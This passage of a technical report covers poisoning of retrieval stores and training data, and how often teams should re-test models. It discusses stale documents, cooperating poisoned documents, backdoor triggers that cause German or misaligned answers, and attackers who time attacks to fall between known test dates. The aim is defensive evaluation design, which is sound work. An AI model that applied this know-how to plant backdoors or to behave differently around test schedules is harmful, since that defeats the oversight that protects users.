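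The figures are approximate, because Qian tested the two largest stores in the table on a sample of 1,500 questions and built the smallest in a different way. He concludes that growth gives some protection but not enough on its own. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also reports that attack success rates consistently fell as the stores grew. How much they fall may depend on the attack. *ToxicRAG* (2026) compared two attacks in stores of 1,000 to 100,000 documents and found that one attack's success rate varied less with store size than the other's, although this was a single run.

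The measured effect of growth also depends on which questions the team tests. Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, found that one attack's documents appeared in the results for all the questions the attacker had written them for. For other questions on the same topic, the rate fell from 90.8% in a store of 10,000 documents to 9.6% in one of 100,000. A team that tested only the other questions might conclude that growth had made the attack harmless, even though its documents still appeared for users who asked the targeted questions.

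Chen and colleagues also compared exact search, which examines every document, with the faster approximate search common in large stores. In a store of a million documents, the share of targeted questions that retrieved another attack's poisoned documents was 17.4 percentage points lower with approximate search than with exact search. Results from a small copy of the store with exact search may therefore not apply to the live system. Changing the search method is another reason to re-evaluate.

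The share of poisoned documents in a store is a poor guide to the danger, because a few documents can dominate the results for one query. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ranking quality from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that relevant documents are nearer the top. In a store of 5,183 scientific documents, five poisoned documents aimed at one query made up 0.10% of the store but reduced the average score of one search method from 0.465 to 0.183. Poisoning all 300 test queries at once raised the share to 22.45% but lowered the score only a little further, to 0.138.

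New data can also add copies of the poison to a store. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 configurations of retrieval systems. Adding a clean database tended to push poisoned documents down the ranking, but poisoning both databases moved them up again. A team that imports several mirrors of one website may therefore strengthen a poison on that site. Retrieving five documents per question instead of two also raised the chance of retrieving a poisoned one by about nine percentage points.

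### Documents that cause harm together

A planted document can be harmless until a particular legitimate document is also in the store. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) studied attacks in which the model gives the false answer only if it sees both. If the legitimate document arrives later, the check on the planted one may find no effect, and the check on the legitimate one will find nothing wrong with it. The paper did not vary the order of arrival, but checking each document alone could not rule out such a delayed attack.

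Whether a defence works can also depend on the number of poisoned documents. One detector, which looks for unusual patterns in the search scores, stopped 59 of 60 bad answers when one passage among the results was poisoned, but none when five were. A team that tests its detector by planting a single document could greatly overestimate its protection.

A defence can also cause new errors. With one poisoned passage per question, a filter called TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses but introduced it into 20 others. When Dahal and Xiong read these responses, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions, because most of the other 14 responses only mentioned or rejected the false answer. The filter helped overall, but a count of blocked attacks would not have included the six new errors. The team has to compare the whole system's answers with and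 without the filter, on both clean and poisoned results.

### Documents that become wrong with age

An accurate document can become harmful even if the store doesn't change. Until 2024, a guide to US law could correctly state that courts deferred to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. The Supreme Court overruled that doctrine that year, which made the guide wrong.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They measured how often an outdated document made a model wrongly answer a question it had answered correctly on its own. In a test of about 50 questions per model, the rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt instructed the models to follow the document. More capable models were also vulnerable, and GPT-5.5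 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers when given one outdated document.

Checking documents on arrival can't prevent this, because the guide was accurate when the verifier approved it. A test of the whole system may also miss the error if the team wrote its reference answers before the law changed, because the outdated answer will match them. The team therefore has to review the answers in its test set as well as the documents in its store.

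Publication dates only slightly help models recognize outdated documents. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document with two different current dates, one before and one after the document became outdated, and the models often failed to adjust their answers. If the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less.

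Ranking newer documents higher reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when documents had no dates, and it could favour the outdated document if the dates were wrong. Recording when each document stops being valid is more useful, but someone has to notice when the facts change.

A team can catch outdated documents by giving each document a review date. Suppose 500 of a store's 10,000 documents become outdated each year. If the team reviews every document once a year, each outdated one stays in use for six months on average, so the store contains about 250 of them at any time. Reviewing every three months reduces this to about 62. The team can save work by reviewing some subjects, such as company history, less often than others, such as medical guidance, and by reviewing all the documents on a subject as soon as it learns of a relevant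 new law or product version.

### Which checks to run on documents, batches and the whole system

The team should check a document's source and content when it arrives, preferably before it becomes searchable. An edited document needs the same checks as a new one. During these checks, the team can also set each document's review date, based on how quickly documents on its subject become outdated.

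Some problems show up only when the team checks documents together. Five documents that all answer the same unusual question might each look harmless, but together they could fill the results for that question. After each import, the team can look for such groups and for copies of existing documents. It can then ask the system questions about the subjects in the batch and compare the answers with those from before the import. An attacker could spread the documents over several batches, so the search for groups should also include other recent imports.

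When the team changes the model, the search method, the number of documents retrieved or a filter, it needs to test the whole system, because any of these changes can alter the effect of documents already in the store. It also needs to run these tests at least once in a fixed period, even if the store and the system stay the same, because documents become outdated. The tests should include questions whose correct answers have changed since the last test.

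## How should the schedule change when a poison's effect can rise and fall?

If a poison's effect only grows, a model that passes today would have passed the same test on every earlier date, so one test at the end of the year can cover the whole year. If the effect can also fall, a model that passes in January and March might still have failed in February. The team can't rule that out from those two tests without assuming something about how long the effect lasts or how fast it can change.

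### The chance of catching a temporary fault

Suppose a fault is visible for *w* days and a team tests every *T* days. If the fault is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, the chance that a test runs while the fault is visible is min(1, *w* / *T*). For a fault visible for 10 days and a team that tests every 30 days, that chance is one in three.

The inspection formula assumed that a fault lasts until somebody finds it. If each fault instead disappears by itself after *w* days, and tests are more than *w* days apart, a test catches the fault with probability *w* / *T*, and catching it prevents half of its harm on average. Tests therefore prevent *λhw*<sup>2</sup> / (2*T*) of harm a day and cost *c* / *T* a day. Both amounts are proportional to 1 / *T*, so changing the interval can't turn a loss into a gain. Testing is worthwhile only if *w* is longer than √(2*c* / (*λh*)),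 which is the interval the original formula gives.

That interval was 20 days in the earlier example. If faults last 30 days, testing every 20 days is still best, and it costs $50 a day in total, compared with $75 for not testing. If faults last 10 days, they do only $25 of harm a day without testing, and every testing schedule costs more than that. The team would then need a cheaper test before it could justify testing frequently.

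This conclusion depends on *h* staying the same, but an attacker who knows when a backdoor works may use it heavily on those days. If the harm were $16,000 a day instead of $1,000, the best interval would be five days, and testing for a 10-day fault would be worthwhile.

### A worked store

A hypothetical data store holds 2,000 clean examples when an attacker adds 5,000 poisoned ones. Each month after that, the store gains 5,000 clean examples and the company retrains its model from scratch.

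| Month | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 71% |
| 1 | 7,000 | 5,000 | 42% |
| 2 | 12,000 | 5,000 | 29% |
| 3 | 17,000 | 5,000 | 23% |

Suppose the effect peaks at a share of about 30% and exceeds the team's limit only near that peak. Tests in months 0 and 3 would both pass, but users would be using the worst model throughout month 2.

The 30% comes from the fixed-total experiment by Clarke and colleagues, where the effect peaked at 9,000 poisoned and 21,000 clean examples. In month 2, the store has the same share of poisoned examples but only 5,000 of them. This is closer to their dilution experiment, where the effect was strongest with 100,000 clean examples, the most they added. The store would take almost 20 months to reach that amount. If its model followed that curve, it would tend to get worse throughout those months, and a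 test in month 3 would be more likely to find the fault than one in month 2.

The peak share also depends on the size of the dataset. Clarke and colleagues trained 13 models on a million examples each, showing each example once, and German answers were most common at shares from about 2% to 50%. So a team can't take a dangerous share from one experiment and schedule a test for the month when its own data store will reach that share.

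The fixed-total experiment is a better guide to a store that keeps only its latest 30,000 records. If poisoned records grew to well over 30% of such a store and then expired, their share would cross 30% on the way up and again on the way down, and the effect could peak both times. The model could pass a test run halfway between the peaks.

### How far apart the tests can be

A limit on how fast the effect can change makes it possible to draw conclusions about the time between tests. Suppose two tests both show an effect of at most *m*, the team's limit is *τ*, and the effect can change by at most *L* per unit of data added. If the store gains *d* units between the tests, the effect can rise only until halfway, because it then has to come down again in time for the second test. It therefore never exceeds *m* + *Ld* / 2, which stays within the limit as long as

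*d* ≤ 2(*τ* − *m*) / *L*.

Suppose the limit is 5%, each test finds an effect of at most 2%, and the effect can change by at most one percentage point per 1,000 records. The team can then test every 6,000 records, but it will know that the effect stayed within the limit only after the next test has passed. Until then, the effect might have kept rising and reached the limit after 3,000 records. A team that wants to be sure in advance must therefore test every 3,000 records.

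The bound must also allow for sampling error. If none of 100 prompts produces the behaviour, the true rate could still be about 3%. Using 3% for *m* instead of zero reduces the spacing in this example from 10,000 records to 4,000.

Estimating *L* is the hardest part, because a backdoor can appear suddenly once there are enough poisoned examples. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with 100,000 clean examples and varied the number of poisoned ones. The table shows how often the model answered the trigger name in German, averaged over three runs. The last column shows the spacing a team would calculate using each slope as *L* and a margin of three percentage points.

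| Increase in poisoned examples | Change in German answers | Points per 1,000 examples added | Calculated spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to 500 | 0% to 18.0% | 180 | 33 examples |
| 500 to 650 | 18.0% to 32.7% | 98 | 61 |
| 650 to 1,500 | 32.7% to 70.0% | 44 | 137 |
| 1,500 to 5,000 | 70.0% to 72.0% | 0.6 | 10,500 |

A team whose store held fewer than 400 poisoned examples would probably see no effect in any test. It would estimate *L* as close to zero and space its tests far apart just before the curve reached its steepest part. If it set *L* to the steepest slope instead, it would have to test after every 33 records.

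Even that might not be enough, because a backdoor's strength also varies by chance. In the four runs by Pallakonda and colleagues that differed only in random seed, attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The rate could therefore change by more than 70 points between two versions with no new records, and no value of *L* per record allows for that. The bound is reasonable for gradual drift, but a team worried about backdoors needs precautions that don't depend on it.

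### Testing every update before release

If a model changes only at updates, testing each new version before release ensures that users get only tested versions, however the poison's effect changes as data arrive. The company in the worked example would run four tests instead of two, and the month 2 test would take place before any user was affected.

AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends running new and previous model versions on the same test datasets and looking for declines in specific areas, which an overall score could hide. It gives no measurements of how much poisoning these comparisons catch.

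The cost of evaluation grows with the number of updates. A company that updates its model daily and runs a $500 evaluation each time would spend $182,500 a year, so it would need a cheaper test or fewer updates. Weekly updates would cut the cost to $26,000, but improvements would reach users later.

This rule does not cover retrieval stores or models that learn from every record, and it can't reveal a backdoor if the tests don't include its trigger.

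### Trying out mixtures in advance

A team can also look for the effect before the store reaches a dangerous mixture. When a new batch arrives, the team trains several trial models on it, each with a different amount of clean data added, and tests them all. For a batch of 5,000 records, it might add 0, 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 clean ones. The four models would train on 145,000 examples in total, only 38% more than the model with the most clean data would use alone.

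The clean records used in a trial have to resemble the batch. In the experiment on gaming a scoring method, Clarke and colleagues kept the poison at 20% of the data and replaced the clean examples with public datasets. The rate of misaligned answers was 15.7% with clean examples of the same kind of task, 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems. The rate with the poison alone was 6.7%, so a trial with the mathematics problems would have shown no increase over the poison alone.

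The test prompts also have to include the trigger. A team can look for features that set the batch apart from the rest of the store, such as a supplier's name or template, and put them into the prompts. An inexact guess may sometimes be enough. In the same experiment, Clarke and colleagues tried a system prompt that resembled the trigger, and the model gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 10.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. In the German experiment, however, names other than Michael had no effect.

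Mixture tests can miss a poison for several reasons:

- The amounts of clean data may be too far apart. If the effect appeared only near a 30% share, the trials above would miss it, because their shares are 100%, 50%, 20% and 4.8%.
- Poison may arrive in several small batches. With 400 poisoned examples and 100,000 clean ones, Qwen3-8B never answered in German, so a team could approve ten such batches separately and end up with 4,000 poisoned examples. The trials therefore have to include other recent batches as well.
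- One run may not show an effect that another run would. In one set of three runs with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the highest rates were 30%, 0% and 0%. If one run in three shows the effect, a team needs eight runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.
- Training a trial model more cheaply can hide the effect. In the same experiment, runs with 16, 32 or 64 examples per training step never produced German. A simpler training algorithm, plain stochastic gradient descent, also removed the effect in the German experiment.

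The team can use the same method to look further ahead by training models on the stores it expects to have in later months. In month 0, the company in the worked example could train one model for each of the next three months, using 51,000 training examples in total, compared with 7,000 for the model it was about to release. If its projection was right, it would see the problem two months before users did.

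The future records don't exist yet, so the team has to make substitutes. Clarke and colleagues had the original model write the clean number lists, which suggests that generated examples can work. The choice of generator matters, though, because random numbers worked less well. With them, Gemma-3-4b-it still learned to answer in German, but at rates of 38% to 46% instead of 88% to 98%, and Qwen3-8B showed no consistent rise.

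Projections can cover deletions too. A team with 20 suppliers could train 20 models, each without one supplier's records, to check whether those records were masking a backdoor planted through another supplier's data. Covering every pair of suppliers would take another 190 models, so this is practical only for a small model or a few large suppliers. No projection covers a supplier that joins later.

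### Unpredictable test dates

The chance of *w* / *T* assumes the fault starts at random. An attacker who knows the test dates can start just after one test and finish before the next, so the chance is zero for any attack shorter than *T*. Random test dates prevent attackers from timing attacks this way, but they make the tests less efficient against faults that start at random.

*FlipIt*, a security paper by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), analyses this choice as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, but neither knows who is in control until they move. Each player's score is the fraction of time they are in control minus a penalty for their moves.

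If the attacker learns nothing about when the defender tests, evenly spaced tests with a random starting date beat any schedule that draws the gaps independently at random, for the same average number of tests. This is because a fault that starts at a random time is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. If every gap is exactly 30 days, the next test comes an average of 15 days after the fault starts. If the gaps are exponential with an average of 30 days, so that a test is equally likely at every moment regardless of when the last one was, the average delay is 30 days.

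The ranking reverses if the attacker learns the date of the defender's last move. If the defender's moves are evenly spaced, the attacker can move right after each one and keep control almost permanently. Exponential gaps make the date of the last move useless for predicting the next one. In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did 15% to 140% better than with exponential gaps alone by adding a fixed wait before the random part of each gap.

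The table applies these three plans to testing and shows the chance that at least one test falls during a temporary fault when tests are an average of 30 days apart.

| Gaps between tests | 10-day fault, random start | 10-day attack, begun just after a test | 20-day fault, random start | 20-day attack, begun just after a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 days | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Exponential | 28% | 28% | 49% | 49% |
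| 10 days, then exponential with an average of 20 | 33% | 0% | 60% | 39% |

The fixed wait works less well for testing models than in the game *FlipIt*, where an attacker keeps control until the defender moves and so gains little from a short wait. A 10-day attack on a model can start and end during the wait, so the wait should be shorter than the briefest attack that would do serious harm.

*Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, uses the same reasoning to criticize the common rule that employees change their passwords every 90 days. For audits of cloud services, it recommends unpredictable spot checks that look like normal requests and whose timing depends on earlier results. Similarly, a team could send its test prompts through the interface its users see, and test again sooner after a suspicious result.

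Moving often enough can also make an attack unprofitable. If each takeover costs the attacker the value of 20 days of control, the attacker can't profit against a defender who retakes control more often than every 20 days, even if the attacker knows the dates. This result doesn't apply directly to re-evaluation, because a *FlipIt* move always restores control, while a test only gives the team information. The team must still find the poison to remove it.

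Random test dates add little for a model that the team tests before every release, because no attacker can get a new version into service between the test and the release. They are more useful for retrieval stores and models that learn continuously. They can also help find faults that no attacker caused. Suppose a supplier's faulty records arrive on the first of each month and an automatic clean-up removes them on the 15th. A test on the 20th of each month would always miss them, but some random dates would fall while the records were still in the store.

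### Cheap checks between full tests

A team can run a small part of its test suite frequently instead of running the full suite more often. *Are We Compromised?* (Pham and Cid, 2012) adds a check to *FlipIt* that lets a player see who is in control, so the player can make a full move only when necessary. Checking first is always at least as good as moving blindly if a check uses no more than a quarter of the resources of a move, and never better if it uses as many as a move.

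Between those values, whether to check first depends on how often the opponent attacks. If a move is as bad for the player as losing eight days of control, and a check is as bad as losing 4.5 days, checking first is better only if attacks come at most once every 64 days. When attacks are more frequent, most checks find a problem and the player has to move anyway. For a deployed model, the move could be restoring a trusted version, which may interrupt the service and discard months of improvements.

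Unlike Pham and Cid's check, which is always right, a small test set will miss some faults. Suppose a full test costs $500 and finds every visible fault, and a small one costs $50 and finds half of them. Running a full test every 30 days costs $16.67 a day and has a 33% chance of catching a fault that lasts 10 days. Weekly small tests cost $7.14 a day and catch the same fault about 61% of the time if each test uses a fresh sample of prompts, because one or two tests always fall within the 10 days. Adding a full test every 90 days brings the total to $12.70 a day, still less than the 30-day full tests alone.

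If the small test uses the same prompts every week, it will keep missing the same faults, and its detection rate will stay at 50%. Replacing some of its prompts each week with others from the full suite covers more of the suite over time.

### Keeping old data and models

A team that keeps versions of its data and models can undo damage and investigate what happened between two tests. AWS recommends keeping versions of both and recording who changed the training data, what they changed and when. The team needs the data versions because, if it restores only the model, it may train the same fault into the next update.

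A company can also test a stored model later. If the model in the worked example passes its test in month 3 but the company then learns of a new kind of trigger, it can test the versions from months 1 and 2 to find out which users were exposed. This doesn't protect those users, but it lets the company measure the poison's effect in the untested months instead of guessing.

Finding the first faulty version takes more work when the effect can rise and fall. Suppose the original version is clean and the 64th update is faulty. If faults never disappear, the team can test the 32nd update, discard half the candidates and repeat, which finds the first faulty version in six tests. If the effect can disappear for a while, the 32nd might pass even though the 20th was faulty, and the team would then search only the later versions and miss the 20th. To be sure of finding every faulty version, the team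 has to test all 63 updates in between.

Storage costs money for as long as the team keeps old versions, although a team that trains only a small adapter can store each version cheaply. Old copies may also contain personal data that the company must delete. If the company removes those records from an archived data store, the archive no longer has the mixture of data that the team tested, so a model retrained on it needs a new evaluation.

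### The responses compared

The table shows the result of applying each response to the store from the worked example. As before, we assume that the effect exceeds the limit only in month 2. We also assume that the prompts include the trigger, that a full test always detects a visible effect, and that a small test detects it half the time.

| Response | Work over the four months | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
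| Full tests in months 0 and 3 | 2 full tests | Missed |
| Full test of every update | 4 full tests | Found in month 2, before release |
| Batch mixed with 0, 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 clean examples | 4 trial models, 145,000 training examples | Missed if the peak is narrow |
| Trial models for months 1 to 3 | 3 trial models, 51,000 training examples | Found in month 0 if the projection is right |
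| Small tests in months 1 and 2, full tests in months 0 and 3 | 2 small and 2 full tests | 50% chance of finding it in month 2 |
| Full tests in two months chosen at random | 2 full tests | 50% chance of finding it in month 2 |
| Full tests in months 0 and 3, with every version stored | 2 full tests, plus later tests of stored versions | Found only afterwards, if the team tests the version from month 2 |

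The mixture tests do badly here because the peak is assumed to be narrow. If the effect followed the curve that Clarke and colleagues measured for 5,000 poisoned examples, the trial with 100,000 clean examples would probably detect it in month 0. Full tests of every update might not detect it until it had grown.

These comparisons are calculations. None of the studies discussed so far compared re-evaluation schedules on a growing store with a planted poison. Wang and Feizi's news-headline benchmark comes closest because it simulates monthly updates, but they used it to assess voting among models and did not vary how often they tested the system.

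To test this directly, researchers could extend that benchmark by planting a poison in an early month, retraining the classifier for each of the 35 months that Wang and Feizi used for testing, and measuring the attack success rate each time. They could then score any schedule by looking up the results for its test dates, without training more models. Because results can vary so much between runs on the same data, each month would need several runs. Five runs for each month would mean training 175 models, which is affordable for a headline classifier but expensive for a large language model.
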